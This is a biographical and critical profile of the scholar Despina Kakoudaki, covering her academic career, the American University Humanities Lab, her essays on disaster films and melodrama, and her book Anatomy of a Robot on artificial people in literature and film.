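# Despina Kakoudaki: her career and work as a scholar of literature and film

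## Education and academic posts, from Athens to American University

Despina Kakoudaki is an associate professor at American University in Washington, DC, and a scholar of literature and film. She has directed the Humanities Lab, a research hub, since its founding in 2014. Her best-known work is *Anatomy of a Robot* (2014), a study of robots, androids, cyborgs and automata in literature and film from antiquity onwards. She has also written about disaster films, melodrama, wartime pin-ups and the Spanish director Pedro Almodóvar.

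Much of Kakoudaki's writing on robots centers on the term "artificial person", which she uses for an imaginary, human-like being that is built or mechanical, and that is alive or can come to life. *Robots and Slaves* (2014), UC Santa Cruz's announcement of a lecture she gave there, lists the usual examples: robots, cyborgs, androids and automata. An android is a robot in human shape, a cyborg is part body and part machine, and an automaton is a self-moving figure, often clockwork. Frankenstein's creature also counts because a man built it, even though it is made of flesh, but a welding arm in a car factory does not, because it is neither imaginary nor human-like. *Despina Kakoudaki*, her American University faculty profile, gives the subject of her book as the "discourse of the artificial person", meaning the whole tradition of stories, images and ideas about these beings.

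In *Are Robots Real?*, a talk at the University of Maryland in 2009, Kakoudaki argued that scientists and humanities scholars need each other's methods to understand robots. Scientists, she said, treat the robot as something research will eventually deliver, while humanities scholars treat it as a fictional figure through which people express feelings about technology, difference and justice, often indirectly. She thought the two approaches belonged together because imaginary robots often inspire research on actual ones, and because the public's fascination with robots comes more from their history in fiction than from any working machine. If she is right, people who build or regulate robots and AI have inherited expectations from novels and films, and would benefit from knowing where those expectations came from.

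She trained in comparative literature, the study of writing across languages, countries and periods, often alongside film, philosophy or the visual arts. English departments mostly keep to texts in English, while comparatists usually read in several languages and trace a problem or figure, such as the artificial person, wherever it appears.

### Athens and Berkeley

Kakoudaki graduated from the University of Athens in 1991 as valedictorian, with a first degree in English and American literature and a minor in linguistics. Her curriculum vitae lists an English-language article on puns and parodies in Thomas Pynchon's novel *Gravity's Rainbow*, published in an Athens journal in spring 1990, before she graduated (Kakoudaki, 2020).

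Kakoudaki studied comparative literature at the University of California at Berkeley, supported from 1991 to 1996 by a Fulbright scholarship. She earned a master's degree in 1993 and a doctorate in 2000. Her three doctoral fields were English and American literature, ancient Greek, and French, and she also reads Latin. She can therefore read the Greek and Latin sources in the original for her history of artificial people, which includes Hollywood androids but reaches back to antiquity.

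Berkeley gave her a Chancellor's Fellowship in 1997 and an award for outstanding graduate teaching in 1998. That June she went back to Athens to run an intensive summer course on theatre, cinema and multimedia for secondary-school theatre teachers.

Her first post after the doctorate was as a visiting lecturer in film studies at Berkeley, where she stayed on for the 2000–2001 academic year. She taught one course on sound and narrative in film history and another on how films represent technology. From then on she worked in both literature and film, and most of what she built at her next two universities was meant to give film a proper place in the curriculum.

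### Harvard, 2001–2007

Harvard hired her as an assistant professor in 2001. She held a joint appointment in comparative literature, the undergraduate literature programme, and the Department of Visual and Environmental Studies, Harvard's department of art and film. In 2006 she became an associate professor without tenure, and she left a year later.

Harvard's department of Visual and Environmental Studies (VES) had taught film and video production since 1969, according to Harvard Magazine's *Cinema Veritas*, but students who wanted to study the history and theory of cinema then had to combine courses from many departments. VES had only one full professor who specialised in film studies, Giuliana Bruno, according to *Film Track To Turn Reels, Heads* (Vozick-Levinson, 2003), a report in the student newspaper *The Harvard Crimson*. Eric Rentschler, who chaired the German department and did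 much of the work of organising film studies, blamed the long delay on a bias towards "book culture" in the Ivy League. VES had agreed with the dean on two new positions in film. Kakoudaki and J.D. Connor together counted as one of them, because VES shared Kakoudaki with comparative literature and Connor with English.

Kakoudaki dates her joint appointment to 2001, but Vozick-Levinson presented her in November 2003 as a new hire, on leave until the following autumn. She was already at Harvard in 2002, when she was nominated for a teaching prize there and sat on a VES hiring committee. The newspaper was probably reporting a change in how VES counted or shared her post.

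A committee of administrators and professors unanimously approved the new major early in 2004, as Hemel reported in *Lights, Camera...Film Studies*. It opened to students that autumn as an honours-only track of 14 courses within VES. Students had to take three introductory courses and at least six advanced courses in film and visual studies. They also had to take two or three courses outside both the department and film, in anything from philosophy to mathematics, because Rentschler reasoned that someone who studies only film doesn't understand film.

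Kakoudaki's share in creating the major is hard to measure. She writes that she "helped create" it, a modest claim that seems accurate. An 11-member faculty group drew up the proposal, Rentschler and Bruno spoke for it in public, and she was on leave during the year it went through. She probably contributed more through her teaching. Rentschler expected her to teach "Histories of Cinema II", one of the three introductory courses, but her own list gives "Histories of Cinema I", which covers the 1890s to the 1930s. She also lectured to 200 students at a time in "Introduction to the Study of Film", a foundation course for the subject.

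Graduate students had no film degree to enrol in, so Kakoudaki and Rentschler founded an interdisciplinary workshop in 2002 for people writing dissertations on film in other departments. From 2005 she worked on the proposal for a doctoral programme. VES was still hiring for it when Vozick-Levinson, in *VES Hires Second Film Studies Professor*, reported the arrival of David Rodowick. Rodowick had already founded film programmes at Yale and King's College London, and Rentschler expected him to play a key role in the graduate plans. Kakoudaki had moved to Washington by the time the Harvard Gazette published *New Ph.D. film program launched* (2008).

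She also curated three public series at the Harvard Film Archive between 2003 and 2006. They covered melodrama from around the world, films of the First World War, and the visual power of objects. The war series ran alongside her class on silent cinema, so that students could see the films in a theatre with an audience.

Kakoudaki's most lasting contribution to literary study at Harvard may have been the literary theory course she redesigned with Barbara Johnson, a theorist known for her close readings and for translating the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. Every first-year doctoral student in comparative literature had to take the course, and Kakoudaki writes that the new version later became the department's standard. She taught the doctoral proseminar with two other colleagues as well, and in 2013 she spoke at a conference session on Johnson's last works.

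Harvard gave her course innovation awards in 2002 and 2003 and research grants in most of her years there. A national fellowship in 2004–2005 supported her book on robots. Several of the doctoral students she advised became academics, including Allyson Nadia Field, who became an associate professor of cinema and media studies at the University of Chicago, and Andrea Bachner, who became an associate professor of comparative literature at Cornell.

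### American University since 2007

Kakoudaki joined American University's Department of Literature in 2007 as an assistant professor, one rank below the untenured post she had left, and became an associate professor in 2013. The university gave her research grants from its Mellon Fund in 2009 and 2013.

Kakoudaki took up the same task at American University that had occupied her at Harvard, building cinema studies, but this time in a literature department. When Harvard approved its film major, Bruno had praised it for placing cinema among the arts. Bruno told Hemel that universities often attach film to literature departments, which she called the more conservative arrangement because it treats film as an offshoot of storytelling. That arrangement suits Kakoudaki's work well enough, since she follows the same figures and plots between page and screen.

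American University approved Kakoudaki's graduate course on film genre in 2009. In 2010 it approved her proposals for a survey called "Cinema and the 20th Century", open to students in any subject, and for a cinema studies track within the literature major. She had sat on the department's temporary film committee since her arrival. In 2011 she became chair of the department's Committee on Film Studies, a job she still held in June 2020, and from 2012 she advised students who chose the track or the minor in cinema studies. American University's *BA in Literature* still lists the minor.

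Her curriculum work went beyond film. She wrote the proposal for a creative writing track and saw it through to approval in 2014. That year she also rewrote the department's requirements in the university catalogue and worked with the registrar on codes to distinguish students in the major's four tracks. Majors still choose among four tracks, according to American University's *Department of Literature*. She later coordinated moving the literature courses into the university's new core curriculum. From 2014 to 2016 she was an elected representative of the College of Arts and Sciences in the Faculty Senate.

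A few of her courses closely follow her research. The oldest is "Robots: Imagination, Fiction and Reality", an advanced interdisciplinary seminar. She taught it first at Harvard and then in Washington, so she was working through the material with students for years before and around the publication of *Anatomy of a Robot*. The course's subtitle matches the argument of her Maryland talk that the robot is both real and imaginary.

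Kakoudaki's graduate course "Frankenstein and Beyond" centres on Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, in which a young scientist assembles a living creature and then abandons it. The subject fits her research on artificial people, and she has lectured and published on the novel and the works it influenced. "Apocalyptic Cinema", an advanced seminar on films about the end of the world, overlaps with her essays on disaster films. It was on her timetable again in spring 2025.

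"Cultures of Information and Technology" seems to be a more recent addition to her courses. She did not list it among them in 2020, but she taught it in autumn 2024, according to American University. It is presumably aimed mainly at students in the department's master's program in Literature, Culture, and Technology. She also taught an introductory course, "Critical Approach to Cinema", that autumn.

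### The Humanities Lab

Kakoudaki was involved in plans to raise the profile of the humanities at American University. She sat on the college's Humanities Initiative Committee from 2008 to 2010, and in January 2014 she was a facilitator at a college-wide retreat on the humanities. Later that year the university founded the Humanities Lab and made her its director.

The Lab's name was chosen to reflect the idea that the humanities act as a "cultural laboratory", in the phrase of American University's *About the Humanities Lab*, where people test ideas and ask questions of texts and of the past without a fixed end in view. The Lab was meant to be a hub that would coordinate research across departments, help new projects start, and reach people outside the university. Its advisory board has included the linguist Naomi Baron, two historians, a scholar of Romantic literature and the dean of the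 college.

The Humanities Lab launched publicly in January 2015. Kakoudaki explained its purpose in *Humanities Lab offers students an alternative learning experience*, an article in the student newspaper, The Eagle. She said that universities in Washington advertise their connections to government, law and international relations, and that their humanities programmes, though excellent, aren't what people hear about first. She also said that people tend to regard the humanities as "an aside to the modern world", and that she wanted to put them at its centre, as a "meeting ground for many different disciplines".

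The first of these is a complaint about publicity, which a lecture series can reasonably address. The second is harder to address because it requires people from other fields to take part. The Lab's programme suggests that some did. It opened on 21 January 2015 with Laura DeNardis, a specialist in internet governance, speaking on where the internet is physically located. The first term's theme was geographies. American University's *Past Events* lists the yearly themes that followed as crisis narratives in 2015–16, energy in 2016–17, revolutions in 2017–18, and art and politics in 2018–19.

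The year on crisis best illustrates the mixture. A sociologist spoke about how American news media described the health risks of the Fukushima nuclear disaster, and a scholar of Arabic literature spoke about the rhyming slogans of the Egyptian revolution. The chief of staff of Washington's Department of Human Services discussed homelessness in the city. The poet Claudia Rankine visited for several events on *Citizen*, her book about race in America. In the energy year, a biologist lectured on how butterflies respond to a warming climate. A lecture by Kakoudaki's colleague Richard Sha on *Frankenstein* and Romantic science came close to her own interests, though robots and AI were never the theme.

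Early on, Kakoudaki and her colleagues wanted students to earn credit for attending the lectures and carrying out a project under her supervision. Students showed interest, but the plan did not start immediately. The Eagle expected no students to take the Lab for credit in its first term because the programme was still too new.

The largest project linked to the Lab is the Humanities Truck, a delivery truck converted into a travelling recording studio, workshop and exhibition space. Dan Kerr, a historian at the university, created it, not Kakoudaki. According to The Eagle's *Professor, alumna collaborate to debut ‘Humanities Truck’* (2018), Kerr had the idea in January 2014, drawing on his earlier work with homeless people and on a similar truck in Philadelphia. The Lab's role was to support the project early. Kerr and two colleagues presented the plan in the Lab's first lecture series in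 April 2015, more than three years before the truck was ready.

The Henry Luce Foundation gave $225,000 for the truck, its equipment and its staff, and the university's Public History Program runs it, according to American University's *AU’s New Humanities Truck Hits the Road Gathering Stories in DC communities*. The truck first went out in September 2018, to a street festival in the Adams Morgan neighbourhood. Faculty and students drive it to different parts of the city, record residents' accounts of their lives, and work with them on exhibitions of the results. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the team used it to deliver more than 2,500 meals and conducted about 150 interviews. The project has held more than 375 events since 2018 and reached nearly 60,000 people, according to Birkmeyer's *D.C.’s Classroom on Wheels* (2024), a Mellon Foundation article with figures updated in August 2026. Mellon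 renewed its funding in 2026.

The truck has probably done more than any lecture to further the Lab's aim of reaching people outside the university, and Kerr deserves most of the credit. The Lab's annual themes end in 2018–19. In June 2026, American University's *Department of Literature Faculty* still listed Kakoudaki as associate professor and director of the Humanities Lab.

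## Essays on disaster films, melodrama and the wartime pin-up

Kakoudaki's essays on subjects other than robots deal mostly with film and popular images. The first, published in 1997, was an article in Greek on urban revival in film, written with Miltos Katsaros for an Athens journal of architecture. She often chooses material that critics look down on, such as volcano films and pin-ups, and looks for recurring story patterns in it, asking how they handle race, gender and politics.

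Melodrama is the idea Kakoudaki uses most. In film studies, it is a mode of storytelling that uses suffering, virtue and strong emotion to make audiences feel moral and political conflict. A mode is broader than a genre, so a war film or a western can also be melodramatic. Kakoudaki took her working definition from Linda Williams, a film scholar at Berkeley, who lists five features. A melodrama starts in a "space of innocence" and moves back toward it. It follows victims who are also heroes until other people recognise their virtue. Any realism serves the emotion and the action, and the plot alternates between help that comes too late and help that comes just in time. The characters represent good or evil.

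### Race in the disaster films of the 1990s

Kakoudaki's longest essay on disaster films grew out of "Melodramas of Black and White", a graduate seminar Williams taught in 1998. She finished it in 1999, but the journal *Camera Obscura* did not publish it until 2002. She was making the last revisions when the attacks of 11 September 2001 took place. She left the argument unchanged and wrote a new opening and an afterword.

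In *Spectacles of History*, Kakoudaki (2002) argued that the disaster films already offered the "adventure of the heart" that William McDonald of *The New York Times* wanted from films, and that it was about race. She was replying to critics who complained that special effects had driven out storytelling. The films came out after the police beating of Rodney King, a Black motorist in Los Angeles, and the riots that broke out in 1992 after a jury acquitted the officers. News reports said that Black and white Americans saw these events in opposite ways. Kakoudaki argued that a comet or an alien fleet gives everyone something they have to see in the same way.

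When she read such a film as melodrama, Kakoudaki looked to the quarrels and reconciliations among the people under threat. She thought the obvious reading, with the comet as the villain, was too easy, because a comet isn't evil and nobody doubts whose side to take against it.

She also sorted the films by the cause of the destruction, since this affects how much anyone in the story can be blamed. Volcanoes and tornadoes have no motives, so in *Volcano* and *Twister* nobody is guilty and the authorities appear mainly as rescuers. The virus in *Outbreak* is traced to a military secret, and the dinosaurs in *Jurassic Park* to a reckless company. Alien invaders can think and plan, and she found that light-hearted films about them, such as *Independence Day* and *Men in Black*, ended with the most fully integrated teams. A few films, including *Strange Days* and *Waterworld*, were meant to warn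 audiences about society and did badly at the box office.

Earlier films about the end of the world, such as *The Day After* (1983), used nuclear war to comment on what governments do. In most of the 1990s films, people don't cause the catastrophe. Even the aliens are usually giant insects that no one expects to negotiate with. As Kakoudaki put it, human responsibility turns into response, and the drama shifts to whether the agencies can work together and the survivors can get along.

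Black men and white women hold a good deal of authority in these films, and Kakoudaki noticed how hard the screenwriters work to justify it. Such films, she wrote, "seem to apologize for the very integration that they take pride in". *Twister* begins in 1969 with a little girl who loses her father to a tornado, so her fearlessness as a storm scientist appears to come from grief. In *Outbreak*, Morgan Freeman plays a Black general who obstructs the search for a cure because a white general is blackmailing him. He recovers his integrity and takes command only after a white colonel appeals to him. Denzel Washington's officer in *Crimson Tide* takes over a submarine only because the white captain has gone rogue.

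In *Independence Day*, Will Smith plays Captain Hiller, a fighter pilot whom NASA has turned down. A white friend tells him he'll never fly the space shuttle if he marries a stripper, and Kakoudaki suggested that the unspoken obstacle was his race. Hiller gets into space once the aliens attack. *Deep Impact* has a Black president, also played by Freeman, but he is in office when a comet is about to hit the earth. She called it cynical to let people into high positions only when the world is ending, yet she thought the films at least made the barrier visible. She conceded that a conservative reading was also possible. She hoped the fantasy might make people with little political representation somewhat more visible, though she warned that reality could take many years to catch up. Americans elected a Black president six years after the essay was published.

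Kakoudaki's argument is weaker where it depends on audiences than where it draws on plots and casting. In *Strange Days*, a device records a person's experience so that others can relive it, and one recording shows two white policemen killing a Black rapper and political leader. Mace, a Black woman played by Angela Bassett, insists on making it public, while the white men around her trade it or cover it up. Kakoudaki thought the film failed because it restaged the King case so openly. She argued that audiences would accept a film in which race was "part of the solution but not the problem". But films fail for many reasons, and *Waterworld* disappointed without restaging any such case.

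### *Volcano* and the wish for unity

Kakoudaki begins her reading of *Volcano* (1997), in which lava erupts under Los Angeles, with the film's trailer. The number 1,500 fills the screen, and she first took it for a death toll. It is the number of known active volcanoes, and the trailer adds that there is at least one unknown one. The fiery letters of the title then burn away until only "LA" is left. Kakoudaki interprets the unknown volcano as the city's economic and racial tension, which goes unnoticed until it erupts.

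She next looks at the heroes' jobs. The man who saves the city runs its emergency services, and the woman who helps him is a geologist. The chief engineer of the underground railway carries a driver through the lava, which kills the engineer and destroys the train. Ordinary people dealt with the crisis in older disaster films, but nearly everyone in this one is at work, and the plot depends on getting the agencies to cooperate. That reminded Kakoudaki of 1992, when soldiers, the FBI, the Border Patrol and the city police were all sent to deal with the riots in Los Angeles.

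This kind of heroism benefits the geologist, who can lecture a room full of men because she knows about volcanoes. Near the end, the two leads compliment each other's methods. She would have evacuated people and let the lava run, while he blew up buildings to divert it and saved more property. Kakoudaki enjoyed the scene's equality but saw a limit to it, since only members of the professional class can be this sort of hero.

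She then finds the exception, a Black man who asks the police for help with fires in his neighbourhood. A white officer refuses and handcuffs him. Later someone else takes the cuffs off, the man helps fight the lava, and the officer finally lets some fire engines go to the neighbourhood. Another white policeman tells the officer he's a good man, though he has only done his job. The Black man is the only hero in the film without a professional role, and he has to prove his usefulness before anybody listens.

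At the end, grey ash and mud cover the survivors, and a small boy says in wonder that everybody looks exactly the same. Rain then brings relief, but it also washes off the ash and reveals the differences that the disaster had hidden. This is the most convincing reading in the essay, because the filmmakers put so much of it on screen. The boy's line needs little interpretation, and people in Los Angeles would easily have noticed the handcuffs five years after the riots.

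Kakoudaki found the same brief unity in the scenes of *Independence Day* where strangers stop in the street and stare up at the spaceships. The historian David Nye had argued that awe at bridges, skyscrapers and rockets lets Americans briefly forget their divisions. Kakoudaki agreed, but thought the scenes were also sad, because the characters know that they don't belong together on an ordinary day. The spaceships they stare at are also the latest computer graphics, so she counted the special effects as part of the story, whereas McDonald had treated them as a substitute for one.

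After the attacks of September 2001, many people said that they had looked like a disaster film. Kakoudaki distrusted the idea that the films had been prophetic. Audiences had enjoyed them, she wrote, partly because the country felt rich and safe, and everyone in the cinema knew that the danger was digital. In a real attack, people are not safe and cannot see the whole event. The attacks also did not produce the single national point of view that the films kept imagining. Americans were arguing about politics again within weeks, which she thought was good news. She also expected the computer industry, which had been working with Hollywood, to work more closely with the state, and pointed to plans for databases of foreign visitors and for facial and retinal identification.

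### Pin-ups, Almodóvar and Hitchcock

Williams herself published Kakoudaki's next essay on popular images, "Pinup: The American Secret Weapon in World War II", in *Porn Studies* (Williams, 2004). Williams set out to show in the collection that scholars should analyze pornography as seriously as any other large part of American culture. Pin-ups, which are mass-produced pictures of attractive women made to hang on walls, are the mildest material in the book. Kakoudaki's title places them within the war effort, and a reviewer in the feminist magazine *Ms.* credited the collection with connecting pin-up girls to "war machinery", presumably because of her chapter.

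Kakoudaki wrote about both the pin-up and the cyborg in an essay published in 2000. In October 2012, she gave a lecture on American pin-ups of the 1930s and 1940s for an exhibition at Winthrop University in South Carolina.

Her work on the Spanish director Pedro Almodóvar brought her back to melodrama, this time in art cinema. BFI's *Hable con ella* describes *Talk to Her* (2002) as two interlocking stories about two men. One is a nurse and the other a journalist, and each is attached to a woman in a coma. The men first sit side by side by chance at a dance performance, then meet properly at the clinic. Kakoudaki wrote about the film twice, in *Camera Obscura* in 2008 and in a book chapter in 2009, and both titles mention coincidence. Realist fiction tends to avoid coincidence, but melodrama relies heavily on it because its plots need someone to turn up just in time or just too late.

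The chapter is in *All About Almodóvar*, which she edited with Brad Epps. She and Epps also wrote the introduction, "Approaching Almodóvar: Thirty Years of Reinvention", and regard Almodóvar as a unique phenomenon in contemporary world cinema.

In June 2010 she wrote for a wider public in *PopMatters*, an online magazine of popular culture. Her main piece used the shower scene in *Psycho* to discuss Alfred Hitchcock's narrative style. According to Kakoudaki, it was accompanied by four short reviews of Hitchcock films, from the silent *The Lodger* (1927) through *Dial M for Murder* and *Psycho* to *Marnie* (1964).

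She has also discussed why the film industry keeps returning to familiar stories. In American University's *Where Literature Meets Film*, she explained that many of the first films illustrated well-known tales, such as the life of Christ, because the attraction was seeing them told in pictures. Superhero films now similarly rely on a guaranteed audience, though a director has to reckon with fans who debate the story online. She thought video games made poor films because it is hard to turn something interactive into something people only watch.

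### Disaster after Katrina, *Contagion* and *Game of Thrones*

Kakoudaki lectured on nation, community and trauma in disaster films in October 2010. In March 2011 she gave a paper in New Orleans on *2012* (2009), another end-of-the-world film by *Independence Day* director Roland Emmerich, and the disaster genre after Hurricane Katrina. Her eight-page article "Representing Politics in Disaster Films" appeared in the *International Journal of Media & Cultural Politics* that December. Katrina does not easily fit the pattern she had described in 2002. The films of the 1990s ended with crowds of uniformed men applauding a successful rescue, but in New Orleans in 2005 the authorities failed, and many of the people they failed were Black.

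Her next essay on the subject examines *Contagion*, Steven Soderbergh's 2011 film about a worldwide epidemic. It appeared in Gledhill and Williams's collection *Melodrama Unbound* (2018), which ranges from theatre in Bombay to postwar Italian cinema. *Life Is Wonderful*, in *Bright Lights Film Journal*, quotes her general claim that disaster films use melodrama to "highlight urgent political and social issues". She argues that they do this by alternating between responsibility and response, the two terms she had used in 2002. The *Bright Lights* article also applies these terms to *Virus* (1980), a Japanese film in which a stolen germ weapon kills nearly everyone on earth.

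In *Contagion*, Gwyneth Paltrow plays Beth Emhoff, a business traveller who is having an affair and becomes one of the first to fall ill. Her employer's logo keeps appearing in the opening scenes, and the company's tree-felling turns out to have set off the outbreak. In *COVID-19 and Contagion*, Poulin reports that Kakoudaki thinks the film implicates the company but leaves most of the blame with the unfaithful woman. Poulin gives the filmmakers more credit, arguing that even a sketchy attack on a corporation goes further than the usual outbreak plot.

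In *Contagion*, the response comes from doctors and officials, as it did in the 1990s, but they are now more flawed. Kakoudaki describes them as "people whose actions combine duty and belligerence, professionalism and self-interestedness". One senior official uses secret information to get his girlfriend out of Chicago before the lockdown. Kakoudaki connects the change to action and disaster films becoming more self-conscious in tone and more politically relevant after 2001. She also points out, as Poulin explains, that connections between people usually solve the problem in stories about global networks, while in *Contagion* they both spread the disease and help contain it.

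Audiences rediscovered the film in early 2020, when much of the world shut down because of Covid-19. Kakoudaki had lectured at the University of California, Los Angeles, in November 2019 on contagion stories and fears about genetics.

"A Virtual Winter: On the Absence of Ecology in *Game of Thrones*" came out in *Film Quarterly* that autumn. The absence is surprising in a television fantasy whose characters keep warning each other that winter is coming. The title of an earlier version, which she presented at a Toronto conference in March 2018, also mentioned computer-generated imagery and climate change. She had written in 2002 that digital effects make frightening nature feel safe, so a computer-generated winter was a natural subject for her. The essay is the most recent one on film in her June 2020 curriculum vitae, and she does not appear to have published another since.

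## How she came to write about artificial people, and what Anatomy of a Robot argues

Kakoudaki published her first essay on cyborgs in 2000 and her book on robots, *Anatomy of a Robot*, in 2014. In the book's acknowledgements, she remembers the project as a collection of scraps with no visible order. Her lectures from those years fit that description, moving from 1990s cyborg films to civil rights and then to alchemy.

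The essay, "Pin-up and Cyborg: Exaggerated Gender and Artificial Intelligence", appeared in *Future Females, The Next Generation*, a collection of feminist criticism of science fiction edited by Marleen Barr. Both the pin-up and the film cyborg are designed, usually to be much more feminine or masculine than most real people. Kakoudaki kept the point about exaggerated gender when she moved on from pin-ups.

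### From the first essay to the book

At Harvard she first lectured on what she called the "cyborg vernacular" in films of the 1990s. By November 2002 she had widened her subject to objects of any kind that come to life. She spoke about "the narrative of animation" at a modernist studies conference that month, and about automata to historians of science in Los Angeles three months later. Besides her seminar on robots, she taught one called "Things Come To Life", about animate objects in literature, philosophy and culture. The US National Endowment for the Humanities funded her 2004–2005 fellowship.

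In February 2006 she gave a lecture at Amherst College called "Becoming Human: Race, Robots, and Civil Rights," the first of her robot lectures with race in the title. The other speakers in the series included Colin Dayan and Paul Gilroy, who have both written about slavery and its aftermath. She had probably thought about the connection between race and robots earlier, given her essay on disaster films, but the lectures suggest that she came to the subject of slavery through animation.

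"Studying Robots, Between Science and the Humanities" began as a paper at Columbia University in February 2007 and appeared in *The International Journal of the Humanities* that December. In between, she presented a paper called "The Robot as an Object of Study" to historians of science, and she reused that title as the subtitle of her 2009 talk at Maryland. Her argument there for combining the two fields is therefore probably close to the article's. She lectured on alchemy in 2010 and on robots and slaves in 2011, and both subjects went into the book.

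By her own account, three scholars helped her find an order. Linda Williams had shown her how melodrama handles race. The Berkeley classicist Leslie Kurke introduced her to a way of thinking about archaic Greek poetry, and at Harvard she worked with Barbara Johnson. Archaic Greek poetry includes artificial people. In Hesiod, who wrote around 700 BC, the god Hephaestus moulds Pandora out of earth as a grown woman, and in the *Iliad* he has golden maidservants who can think and speak.

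Kakoudaki was puzzled that artificial people, who stand for the future, kept appearing in such an old and repetitive story. In American University's July 2014 interview *We, Robot*, she said the topic seemed "perennially new" even though it was "one of the oldest things in the book".

### Three premises and a faulty family tree

The first of Kakoudaki's three premises is that stories about artificial people are older than modern technology. She told American University that they go back to ancient myths about how people were created, and that they copy those myths. God's creation of Adam, for example, was probably the model for the golem, the clay man of Jewish folklore. She also warned against explaining each robot story only by the period it comes from.

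Her second premise is that the stereotypes reveal how the tradition works. Kakoudaki collects the lightning, the metal skull and the robot who longs to be human, which a critic who wants originality will tend to skip. She had collected the plots of volcano films in much the same way. Her theory is that whatever storytellers seem unable to leave out must serve some purpose for them.

The third premise is that artificial people are compelling because they are unreal. A story about a robot who wants to marry lets people argue about marriage, rights or work through an imaginary character, whether or not anybody could build such a robot.

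These premises explain why she objects to a familiar history of the robot, in which a single idea seems to move from the stage to the laboratory. That history begins with *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot". It continues with Elektro, the seven-foot metal man that Westinghouse showed at the New York World's Fair in 1939, and ends with ASIMO, the walking robot that Honda presented in 2000.

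Kakoudaki considers this line tempting but faulty, and the details support her. Čapek's robots are living workers, made in a factory from artificial flesh, who rise up and kill nearly everyone. Elektro was a fairground attraction that talked using a record player. Honda's engineers wanted a machine that could walk without falling over. ASIMO walks much better than Elektro, but it doesn't bring anyone closer to the events of *R.U.R.*, which is about labour and revolt.

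The journals *Science Fiction Studies*, *Contemporary Literature* and *Technology and Culture* reviewed the book, as did the science fiction website SFcrowsnest, whose editor, Geoff Willmetts, was more critical. In his review, *Anatomy Of A Robot by Despina Kakoudaki*, he thought she was "pushing it" by including the golem and the mechanical beings of myth, and objected that Frankenstein wanted to make new life, not a robot. But he also noticed that Čapek's robots read more like human-looking androids. If the first characters called robots were made of flesh, it is hard to exclude Frankenstein's creature on the grounds that it is too.

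Willmetts's complaint about selection is harder to answer. He wondered whether Kakoudaki would cover the whole field or only the examples that interested her. Someone who uses repetition as evidence can always pick the stories that repeat. Her best defense is that her examples span many centuries and several media, though they are not a systematic sample.

### Artificial births and mechanical bodies

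Each of the book's four remaining chapters covers an element that recurs in stories of artificial people. The first is the artificial birth. Kakoudaki (2014) concedes that it is odd to speak of birth, since not being born is one of the most fascinating things about these characters. But she thinks that asking where artificial people come from leads back to a much older question, "where do people come from?"

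The animating scene, in which lifeless matter comes to life, answers that question by reversing what happens in nature. Conception and pregnancy are slow and hidden inside a woman's body, while in the stories the process is quick and visible, often with no women or family present. At least one sign, such as an eye opening, shows that the change has happened. This gives the scene a clear before and after, which suited cinema well. Mary Shelley gives the moment only a few lines in *Frankenstein*, and the bubbling liquids and hunched assistants came later, from film.

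In *Unmaking People* (2018), where she restates the chapter, Kakoudaki adds that the scene is a death scene played backwards. In front of an audience, the artificial person gains the speech, movement and awareness that a dying person gradually loses. People can watch a death from beginning to end, and she thinks storytellers borrowed its gradual pace to make a birth that people could watch.

Artificial people nearly always start life as adults. Examples include Pandora, Galatea, the statue who comes alive for her sculptor, and the replicants, the manufactured workers of the film *Blade Runner*. An adult newcomer gets none of the protection a society owes to children and can go straight to work as a soldier, a servant, a sex worker or a perfect wife. I think this convention is important because it prepares for most of what Kakoudaki later argues about slavery.

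The second element is the mechanical body. Kakoudaki observes that artificial bodies come in separate compartments. Frankenstein's creature has stitched parts, later robots have no body fluids, and the killer in *The Terminator* wears living skin over a metal skeleton. For American University, she compared the Terminator, a machine inside what looks like a man, with Tony Stark, the hero of *Iron Man*, who is a man inside a machine. Early in *The Terminator*, the killer's abusive and murderous behaviour looks like ordinary human cruelty.

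People also envy the mechanical body. Lieutenant Commander Data, the android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, seems to have no emotions, and Kakoudaki thinks viewers like him partly because they sometimes wish they were immune to emotion too. She finds a trace of that wish in everyday remarks about being "on automatic pilot".

*Historicizing the Human* (2015), a review in *Science Fiction Studies*, called the book "engaging" and praised her choice of opening picture, which comes from the 1973 film *Westworld*. It shows a technician working on a robot cowboy whose face has come off and rests on his chest. The reviewer thought it a fitting start to a study of what is inside and outside a body, and of who owns that body.

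Willmetts liked this chapter less because it moves away from films and books into what he called "deeply worded meaning". He joked that Kakoudaki had swallowed a dictionary, and doubted that she had got her message across. Her publisher calls the book accessible, and its ideas are mostly simpler than its vocabulary, but a general reader who meets a phrase like "significatory quest" in the first chapter may well agree with Willmetts.

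### The mechanical slave and "The Bicentennial Man"

The third element is the mechanical slave, an artificial person built to serve. Kakoudaki ties this figure to the history of slavery, and her chapter on the mechanical slave discusses Isaac Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man" (1976) at length. Asimov's robots obey three laws. They may not harm a human being, they must obey human orders unless that would cause harm, and they must protect themselves unless that conflicts with the first two laws.

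Andrew Martin begins as a family's household robot. He has a gift for carving wood, earns money from it, and asks to buy his freedom. A court grants it, ruling that nobody may deny freedom to a being with a mind advanced enough to want it. Andrew then starts wearing clothes. *"The Bicentennial Man" by Isaac Asimov* (2014), a blog review, recounts that on his way to the library he meets some young men who order him to undress and take himself apart. He is legally free, but he still has to obey them. A member of the family rescues him, and a campaign follows for a law against such orders.

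He changes his body as well as his legal position. He moves into an android body and designs artificial organs that let him live more like a human being. Human patients receive the same organs, so human and android bodies grow more alike. His lawyers deliberately lose a case about a person with an artificial heart, in order to get a broad ruling that such devices don't make anyone less human.

After that, only his brain sets him apart. According to Writing Atlas' *The Bicentennial Man*, Andrew's last step is to have an operation that will let him die within about a year, because he decides that people will never accept an immortal as human. The robot surgeon at first refuses to harm him, and Andrew has to point out that he is a robot too. The operation that will make him human therefore depends on his not being human yet. The world president declares him a man on his two-hundredth birthday,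 shortly before he dies.

Kakoudaki uses the story to illustrate how an object gradually becomes a subject by acquiring rights. It also briefly shows the reverse, which she calls de-animation, when the young men treat a free person as scrap. The story fits her account of the animating scene unusually well because Andrew's death completes his birth as a human being.

Other readers have independently seen slavery in Asimov's work. *Isaac Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" and Chris Columbus' Bicentennial Man*, a blog post published in 2009, five years before her book, found the basic structure of American slave narratives in Asimov's story. Blum, in *Robots, Slaves, and the Paradox of the Human Condition*, compares the Three Laws to the slave laws of Britain's American colonies, which were also meant to keep a system of forced service working.

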